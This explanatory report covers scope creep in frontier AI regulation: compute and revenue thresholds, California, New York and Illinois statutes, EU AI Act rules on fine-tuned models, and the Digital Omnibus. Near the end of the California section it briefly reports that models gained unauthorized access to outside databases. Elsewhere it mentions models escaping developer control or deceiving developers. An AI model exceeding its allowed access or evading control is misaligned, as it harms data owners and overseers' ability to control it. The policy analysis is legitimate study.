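# Scope creep in AI oversight: from frontier models to downstream uses, and the legal limits on it

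## What frontier oversight covers and how it can widen

Frontier AI oversight means the rules, reviews and promises that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the few at any time that can write software, explain a blood test and plan a research project. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, three US states and the European Union now have statutes for such models. Each statute has its own definition of them, usually based on a numerical threshold such as the amount of computing used in training.

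Frontier statutes are a small part of AI law. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision software. A ban on faked campaign videos is a separate law, and hardly anyone would call it an extension of frontier oversight. The dispute over scope starts when rules for a handful of models also bind the companies that modify those models, the businesses that build on them or the people who use them.

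### One product, from the chips to the patient

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. The paper identifies about 9,700 actors in public documents, many with several roles at once, so real chains branch and loop. In a simpler, straight chain, a cloud company rents chips to a developer, which uses them to train a model. A second company, the downstream modifier, fine-tunes the model by training it further on narrower data, such as medical conversations. A clinic, the deployer, offers its patients an app that runs on the fine-tuned model, and a patient uses it to ask about a rash.

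A cloud company bills by usage, so it already measures chip-hours, operations and energy, and regulators could use those measurements at little extra cost. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) considers having the company check who the customer is, what type of work the chips are doing, and how much computing it takes. The company can also cut a customer off at once. It can't tell from these measurements whether a model will be used by a clinic or a fraud ring, so Curl and Rozenshtein regard rules this far upstream as blunt. They also worry that officials might use the power to cut customers off against companies that the governing party dislikes.

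The developer knows most about the model itself, including how much computing power went into it, how it scored on tests for dangerous abilities, and how well the company protects its weights (the learned parameters) from theft. An overseer learns these things mainly from the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill as of January 2026. It concluded that regulators had no reliable, independent way to find out which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to hand over summaries of risk but not the underlying test data.

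When a company fine-tunes a model, an overseer would want to compare the model before and after, because fine-tuning can add abilities and remove safeguards that the original developer trained in. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that rules on the original developer may then lose their effect. But the paper also warns that regulating modifiers directly may be impractical and may stifle innovation, because they are many, varied and growing in number. It recommends starting with duties on the original developer to limit what modifiers can do to a model. It adds that direct rules might still make sense for modifiers who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level despite those duties.

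An overseer at the clinic can see the app's results, so it can set a maximum error rate for diagnoses and use real cases to check whether the app meets it. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulate safety in their own fields. But while the clinic knows how doctors and patients use the app, it may never hear of a failure that the developer found months earlier. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem partly to commercial secrecy.

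Overseeing the patient's use would mean monitoring the conversation, and perhaps identifying the person typing. An investigator could use logs of the questions and answers to reconstruct how a harm came about, but the logs would also contain what the patient wrote about the rash and anything else they confided. Oversight at this point means reading a private person's words, whereas everywhere else in the chain it means inspecting an organisation's conduct.

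Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works. An overseer who wants that understanding must either gather information from every actor or hold one company accountable for what the others do. Oversight therefore tends to widen even when nobody is trying to expand their own power.

### Why regulators began with the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for starting with developers. Its two dozen contributors came from universities, think tanks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would bind.

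"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, bases its case for oversight on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users keep discovering new ones after release, so rules aimed only at hospitals or power stations may miss them. Second, safeguards against misuse can fail because people find prompts that get around them. Third, models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost vastly less, so far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could make one. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. This spread is probably the strongest reason to step in early, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

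They considered measures ranging from voluntary certification to mandatory reporting, fines, and a government licence to release a model and perhaps to train one. They wanted licences only for the riskiest work and thought requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They were also uneasy about regulation in general, because rules made too early might reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change, and might strengthen the largest firms. They asked governments to keep the burden as light as possible, especially for developers with fewer resources.

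There are also practical reasons to focus on frontier models. Training them costs so much that few companies attempt it, which makes those companies easier to monitor. Some problems are also better fixed in the model itself. When a model reproduces sensitive training data, for example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats a fix in the model as more reliable than separate filters in every app. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate in which advocates of model-based rules promise to put the paperwork on developers and leave users free, while advocates of use-based rules want developers free to experiment without licences and technical standards. A regime that binds both developers and users loses the main attraction of each approach.

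The case for regulating the model also assumes that training largely settles what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this is less and less true. Abilities can grow after training, through more computing power at the time of use, tools and software around the model, or access to restricted data. A count of training operations would not capture these gains. For example, one technique brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using more computing power for each answer. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model that engineers connected to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw.

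Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would keep model-level rules and greatly extend oversight to cover finished systems, companies, AI agents and cloud services. But they grant that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capabilities. By their reasoning, the clinic's app should not fall under frontier oversight merely because it uses a frontier model.

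### Scope creep and the four directions of widening

Scope creep is the widening of an oversight regime beyond the models, companies or purposes for which its makers set it up, especially without a fresh decision by a legislature. The closest scholarly concept is "function creep", which the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines, in an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Scope creep in oversight is likewise gradual enough to escape notice, and it alters the regime's character, so people who accepted the original have grounds to object. An essay from the AI Now Institute describes function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems operate rather than an exception. If oversight regimes behave similarly, their founders' intentions offer little protection, and the wording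 of the rules matters much more.

When a legislature openly decides to regulate more, the word "creep" does not fit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of California's data-breach law, which the state has amended several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats came in. Legislatures also narrow their laws. In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to drop its coverage of distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

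Wider oversight is harder to classify as scope creep when a legislature has authorized the widening in advance. The AI Act lets the European regulator consider measures other than training compute, such as the number of business users, when it decides which models pose "systemic risk". A developer whose model comes under stricter duties because of those measures cannot say that lawmakers never allowed it, even though they did not vote on that model or anything like it.

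Widening can go in four directions, and the clinic's app could meet any of them:

- More models. A rule for the largest models comes to cover the smaller, cheaper one behind the app.
- More companies in the chain. The fine-tuner takes on duties that used to belong to the developer. The AI Act already has a rule of this type for "high-risk" systems: as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, a company that substantially modifies one becomes its provider in law.
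- More uses. Officials who began with cyberweapons start to ask about medical advice, or about opinions. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, imagines a government that first approves models for their guardrails against hacking and later, under another administration, makes approval depend on what the models say. This is a hypothetical, but it requires no new law, only a new condition.
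- Individual users. The patient has to prove who they are before using the app, or the company reports what they typed to the police.

An oversight regime can expand far in one direction without expanding in the others. For example, an identity check for users of one company's model would affect millions of people without adding any models to the list of those covered.

Some critics think oversight reaches too far and fear that officials will gain unchecked power over general computing, including who may train models and who may rent or use computing power. Others worry that it falls short because rules focused on the model will miss harms that come from how people alter it, combine it with other tools and use it.

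### Instruments, and who may use them

How easily a regime widens depends a good deal on its legal form. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. SB 53 is a statute, and so in substance is the AI Act, although it is officially a "Regulation", the EU's term for legislation that applies directly in every member state. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. In September 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to report on frontier AI development, including safety test results. Agencies normally have to give public notice of such rules, a duty that LSU Law Center's *The Delegation Problem* traces to a worry that agencies could make binding law in secret.

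An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Presidents can issue and undo these orders quickly. President Biden's 2023 order called for reports on large computing clusters, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A company-specific order binds one named firm. The main American type is the "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs an export licence for specified transactions. The department can send one without the public notice that a regulation usually needs. Export controls became a pressing issue for AI developers in June 2026, when the government issued an order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

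A voluntary commitment, such as a developer's published plan for testing its models, is a promise that no law compels, but it can become binding. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to sue developers who break their own safety frameworks, for up to $1 million. Official pressure can have the same effect without a statute, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to release a product may not feel free to refuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and a bad model for AI, but finds that it at least offers due process, some predictability and supervision by Congress. It says the White House's ad hoc handling of frontier models lacks all three.

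All binding federal instruments below a statute face the same constraint, because an agency has only the authority that Congress delegates to it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission wanted state regulators to use its depreciation method for telephone equipment when they set rates for calls within a state. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission because the statute denied it that power. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, the agency could not override state rules merely because it thought this would best serve federal policy.

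Officials who want to extend frontier oversight from the developer to the fine-tuner, the clinic or the patient need statutory language that permits it, as well as a good policy reason. An executive order can tell an agency how to use its powers, but it cannot grant powers that Congress withheld. A letter to one company needs a basis in statute, as does a rule for a whole industry. Voluntary arrangements largely avoid this requirement because a company that has agreed to something has no order to challenge in court.

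## Thresholds that decide which models and companies are covered

Numerical thresholds in frontier AI laws are usually based on the amount of computing used to train a model, its developer's revenue, or the model's performance on tests. These quantities change at very different speeds, so the choice of measure strongly affects which models and companies the law covers five years later.

### What each kind measures

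Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The usual threshold in American law is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a survey of such definitions, explains that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply, and that others can check the figure with some confidence. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger.

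A threshold based on tested capability is closer to what lawmakers worry about. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, so this threshold suits rules on release better than rules on training. Good tests for general-purpose models are also hard to design. Revenue is the easiest to look up, but it only indicates how much compliance work a company can afford, not what its model can do.

How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as the numbers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined them differently in two versions. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so it would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final version covered a model only if its training used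 more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded some models above the 10^26 threshold.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for it, but there was some rationale. *Legal Considerations* points out that the most capable models of the time had used about half that much compute or less, so a model above the threshold would have been beyond anyone's experience. That rationale stopped applying in February 2025, when xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to cross the threshold.

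### Three states with one definition

California, New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and whoever trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

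| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Partly January 2027, mostly January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Exclusive power to bring civil cases |

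California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its model and to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and, every three months, send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

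*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York adds a registration duty. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of who owns the company and pays a share of the regulator's costs, and each day without a filing costs it $1,000. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

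The penalties of up to $3 million apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report and disclose incidents, but the section on violations sets no fine for failing to do so.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring yearly audits by outsiders. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the act will also affect ordinary businesses, as vendor contracts and purchasing checks come to include its audits and disclosures. This is a forecast to clients about duties, most of which start in 2028. If it is right, the law will affect companies far below both thresholds through their suppliers, without any official widening its scope.

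In *Regulating the Frontier*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This endorsement is notable coming from a free-market think tank, but it depends on the laws remaining mostly about disclosure, and the Illinois audits already go a little beyond that.

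### Whether fine-tuning counts

California and New York both count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Illinois matches California's language, which would mean fine-tuning counts there too. So a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations, although neither stage would exceed it alone.

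Suppose a company fine-tunes someone else's model for medical conversations. The original model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the company adds 10^22 of its own. The modified model's total is over the threshold. But California's statutory definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, describe a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. The company has used one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the statute. The wording leaves some room to argue otherwise, because the count includes the original training run without saying who must have carried it out.

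SB 1047 would have settled when a company that fine-tunes a covered model is itself covered. The bill would have applied only if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The three enacted laws have no such provision.

### Who may move the line

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions that decide which models and companies are covered. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether those definitions still fit the frontier and may recommend changes. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes this review as a response to "scope creep", since more developers could cross a fixed threshold as computing improves. The department must also consider whether a company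 could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Both criteria favor thresholds based on compute and revenue over thresholds based on tested capability.

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general periodically update the definition of a foundation model, the broader category that includes frontier models. The draft would also have required audits from 2030. The legislature removed both provisions. The enacted law blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

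New York gives its regulator more discretion. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could add to the duties of companies already covered without new legislation. It can't change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, which are in the statute, but it will recommend updates in a yearly report starting in 2028.

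Illinois used the same two figures in its act. *Legal Considerations* explains that an agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. Congress could still displace all three laws.

These arrangements restrain officials, but they don't stop more developers from reaching a fixed threshold. The research group Epoch AI, in projections cited by the Center for Data Innovation, expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If no legislature acts, a rule meant for a handful of models will cover a couple of hundred, and the requirement for new legislation will help keep that wider scope in place. The revenue test limits this effect, since most of the duties apply only to large companies. But New York's definition doesn't adjust the revenue threshold for inflation, so it too will slowly cover more firms.

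### Hanson's argument that scope must expand

The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias (2026), argues that any rule tied to a fixed level of AI power inherently expands in scope. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. More countries, firms and organizations can therefore afford to make, buy or rent an AI of any given power. A regulator that wants to keep such AIs under constant control has to oversee more data centers, and then ordinary chips. Since no natural line separates AI from other software, Hanson thinks the agency might end up overseeing most software and hardware.

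If some level of performance costs $100 million today and that cost falls tenfold each year, it will be $10 million after one year, $1 million after two and $100,000 after three. The result is very sensitive to the rate. Across Hanson's range, the cost after three years would be anywhere from about $3.7 million to about $3,700, a thousandfold difference, and the number of actors to regulate would be quite different at each end.

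Hanson's estimate, however, concerns the cost of answering questions, while the state laws apply to those who train models. Cheaper answers mean more users, which matters for a rule on customers but doesn't make those customers developers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) has better figures for training. It assumes that each year the computing a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Together these cut the cost of training to a fixed standard by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Only the hardware gain, however, lowers the cost of reaching a threshold set at a fixed amount of computing.

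| Hypothetical cost of $100 million today | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering fixed questions, Hanson's central estimate | 10× | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Training to a fixed standard, rates from Gundlach and colleagues | 3.9× | $26 million | $6.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Buying a fixed amount of computing, hardware rate only | 1.4× | $71 million | $51 million | $36 million |

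Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a rule like the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which would have kept 2024 performance as the standard indefinitely. On these assumptions, a company could have trained a covered model for under $2 million within three years. The argument is weaker against the laws that states passed, because the cost of reaching their compute threshold also falls, but slowly, and much of the projected growth in covered models probably comes from developers spending more.

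Hanson also makes a political argument, without giving examples, that regulatory agencies tend to expand even when neither technology nor public opinion has changed. So far, state legislatures have mostly resisted such expansion. California refused its attorney general the power to update a key definition, and New York dropped distilled models from coverage. But New York's amendment also removed a $100 million minimum for computing costs, the kind of condition that would have exempted cheaper models over time.

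### Capable models below the line

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too few models. If developers learn to do more with less computing, a model can match last year's best models and stay under 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation lists several shortcuts, including distillation and pruning (removing the less useful parts of a large model), that reproduce much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. As a result, two models with the same abilities can face different rules.

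Gundlach and colleagues take this much further. They compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and the paper uses a published formula for how loss falls with compute C:

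Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, since no amount of computing makes human text perfectly predictable. Ten times the computing removes about 30 percent of the error above that floor. Each further tenfold increase removes 30 percent of a smaller amount, so the leader gets smaller improvements from larger increases in computing.

According to the paper's equations, the leader's advantage peaks at about 0.2 units of loss, a little over three years after the starting budget was state of the art. After ten years the advantage is below 0.1, even though the leader is by then spending more than $300 million and the other $1,000. With an older scaling formula, the peak comes after about ten years.

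The model makes the strong assumption that both developers are learning from the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain what happens when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, and developers now rely on both. A small difference in loss can also come with a large difference in ability, because a model may have to master arithmetic to predict just a few words correctly. A slight advantage may also decide a contest between an attacker and a defender.

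The paper's data are mixed. Among commercial models, the best one priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (word fragments) has been catching up quickly with the best at any price, which supports convergence in what people can cheaply use. For training, the researchers had data only on the sizes of openly released models, where the gap looked constant or even growing. They call this evidence inconclusive. So far, the claim that a thousand-dollar training run will approach the frontier comes from the paper's equations rather than its data.

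Even a weaker version is a problem for a fixed threshold. The paper describes a "governance window" in which a few large developers are well ahead and rules can target them. Once the window closes, governments that want to limit access to powerful models must either monitor far more actors or regulate something else, such as data or algorithms. Hanson foresees much the same choice and treats it as a reason not to start regulating, while Gundlach and colleagues argue for preparing.

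### Moving the line, or drawing it around companies

One response to both problems is to raise the threshold as the most capable models improve, so that it always covers only those models. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it also uses a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to plan for updating the threshold's number and, if necessary, replacing the metric.

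Past experience supports that advice. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. According to *Legal Considerations*, operations per second eventually became obsolete as a measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

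Whether a threshold should rise as models improve depends on the danger. If the danger is that the most powerful AI might escape human control, older models may matter less, as Hanson grants, because stronger ones could help contain them. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that help is just as useful after better models appear, and a rising threshold would release the model from oversight while it was still dangerous. The state laws list both kinds of harm, so no single rule for moving the threshold would suit everything they are meant to prevent.

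Hanson also objects that if regulation does hold back the most powerful models, everyone else will catch up with them, and the number of actors at the frontier will grow anyway. This objection applies to a cap on capability, but it has little force against SB 53, which requires disclosure without limiting what developers can build.

The other reply is to regulate companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in their paper on entity-based regulation. The states have partly adopted this approach with their $500 million revenue test. The test still works well as computing gets cheaper, since a university laboratory doesn't become a large company when chips improve. It also suits a law about company conduct, such as how a firm guards its model's weights.

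But a revenue test can pick out the wrong firms. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product has almost no revenue, so it would escape the heavier duties whatever it was building. The test also counts all of a company's revenue, including its affiliates', not just what it earns from AI. A bank or supermarket chain easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and most such companies remain outside the category only because of the cost of 10^26 operations. As that cost falls, the first new "large frontier developers" might be businesses that few people associate with frontier AI. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds for keeping the law's scope clear and narrow "for now", which seems about right.

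### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The fullest review of it so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. They are well informed but not detached, because some of them helped write the California report that inspired the law and one contributor has since joined Anthropic.

Their account gives no sign that California has stretched the law to smaller models or to the businesses that use them. The approach has spread to New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists a Michigan bill among further examples. These extensions are not scope creep, because each goes through a legislature.

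Most of the shortcomings that the Carnegie review identifies involve oversight that covers too little. Over the year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The review says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must strengthen the pool of people able to check companies' claims. The law's wording may be part of the problem, because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A database break-in by a model that hurt nobody would probably not qualify, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

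The review leaves open who should be covered, and treats this as one of the early choices that will shape the regime for years. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027.

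## The EU AI Act: from models to modified models and applications

The strictest model rules in the EU's AI Act start at 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the American figure, and lighter duties start at 10^23. The Act also regulates AI by use, so either set of rules can apply to a company that modifies a model or builds an app on it.

### A law about uses gains a chapter on models

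The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose, banning a few (such as social scoring by governments) and setting requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the Act they adopted in 2024 had a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. This greatly widened the Act's scope, but it was not scope creep because legislators did it openly.

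The chapter applies to a model's "provider", usually the company that develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list every provider's duties. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough documentation to understand what the model can do and to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

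The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A developer that expects to exceed this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, often before training has finished. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept the developer's own safeguards as a reason. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

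The Act sets no compute figure for the lower tier, so the Commission supplied one. It generally regards a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The figure is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that figure when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

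The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through a "delegated act". Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. They have no such veto over the guidelines, which contain the rule on modified models. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and can rewrite them without a vote.

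### One third of the original computing

The Act's preamble recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company doing the fine-tuning takes on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

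If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model by using more than 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount. This is also the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk in a model built from scratch. The company that fine-tunes a model for medical conversations with 10^22 operations has used one three-thousandth of the original amount, and would need to do a thousand times as much training to reach the threshold.

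The Commission chose a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. If N is the number of parameters, D the original developer's data and d the modifier's data, then

modifier's computing ÷ original computing ≈ (N × d) ÷ (N × D) = d ÷ D

N cancels out because both companies are training the same model, so a modifier reaches the threshold when it trains on about a third as much data as the original developer. If the original developer used 15 trillion words, the modifier would need about 5 trillion, far more than any collection of medical conversations is likely to hold. The amount of data tracks the amount of computing less closely in reinforcement learning. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data, including the samples that a company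 throws away.

Developers often don't disclose their compute figures. If a modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold.

| Original model | Operations used to train it | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Model just inside the systemic-risk tier | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
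| The example above | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Systemic-risk model, figure unknown | Modifier can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model, figure unknown | Modifier can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Because of the substitute, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example crosses the threshold only if it doesn't know the original figure. Whether the company has legal duties can therefore depend on whether the original developer discloses that figure.

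The modifier's duties depend on the original model. If that model posed no systemic risk, the modifier documents only its own changes and training data. If it did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk duties. The reasoning is that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of so much extra training.

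The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing it takes, because the Commission counts it as part of the same model's lifecycle. Many companies fine-tune a model through its developer's online service without holding the weights. When they do, the Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier. Control of the weights may be an important factor, so the developer could be responsible.

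### Too high, or too easy to move

The Commission defends the test mainly as a way to keep most modifiers outside the rules. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning is not covered. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may meet the test today and describe it as primarily forward-looking. This approach is close to what Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommended.

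Those who want more oversight object that computing is a poor measure of what a modification does. Removing a model's trained refusals can take far less than a hundredth of the original computing, yet it could plausibly alter the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's own criterion. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still call that modifier a provider, but a company reading the guidelines would be unlikely to expect that.

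The compute thresholds also leave a gap. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicator it isn't a provider, and the first company's own model was below the threshold, so apparently neither company has the systemic-risk duties.

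Modifiers below the threshold also depend on what the original developer chose to publish. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. About 75 percent had some safety-specific content in their documentation, and 21 percent had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones. The 75 percent figure probably overstates how many models have useful safety content, because the researchers searched for keywords and a vague disclaimer would count. Chae and colleagues recommend standard safety cards and licences written for AI models, which would help modifiers without making them providers.

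Those who fear overreach are concerned less with the one-third figure itself than with how easily it could change. The Commission expects more modifiers to qualify as they use more computing, and says its approach may change with the technology and the market. It could bring in many more companies by lowering the fraction from a third to a hundredth, without a vote by legislators. So far, though, the Commission has used its discretion to narrow the rules. When it set the 10^23 figure, for example, it dropped smaller academic models from its reference examples because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

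### Article 75 and the Digital Omnibus

Each member state's market surveillance authorities supervise most applications. Article 75 makes an exception. Its original version put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, in charge of monitoring an AI system when the same company had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If a developer sells access to its model and also runs its own chatbot on it, the AI Office can look at both.

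The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law amending the Act, rewrote this article. A Council of the EU document lists among the proposal's aims the centralising of oversight over "a large number of AI systems". Parliament and the Council adopted the final version in June 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes three main changes to the AI Office's reach:

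- The office's competence over these systems is now exclusive, so national authorities can ask it to act but can't act in its place. It has four months to tell them whether it will.
- The model and the system no longer have to come from the same company. It is enough that their makers belong to the same corporate group.
- The office also supervises any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, these are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

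The last change extends oversight furthest from frontier models. It applies even to systems that don't use a general-purpose model, so the AI Office could supervise a system that ranks videos on a large platform. It also covers outside suppliers. A small company whose moderation tool runs inside such a platform would answer to the office for that tool, even if the company had never trained a general-purpose model.

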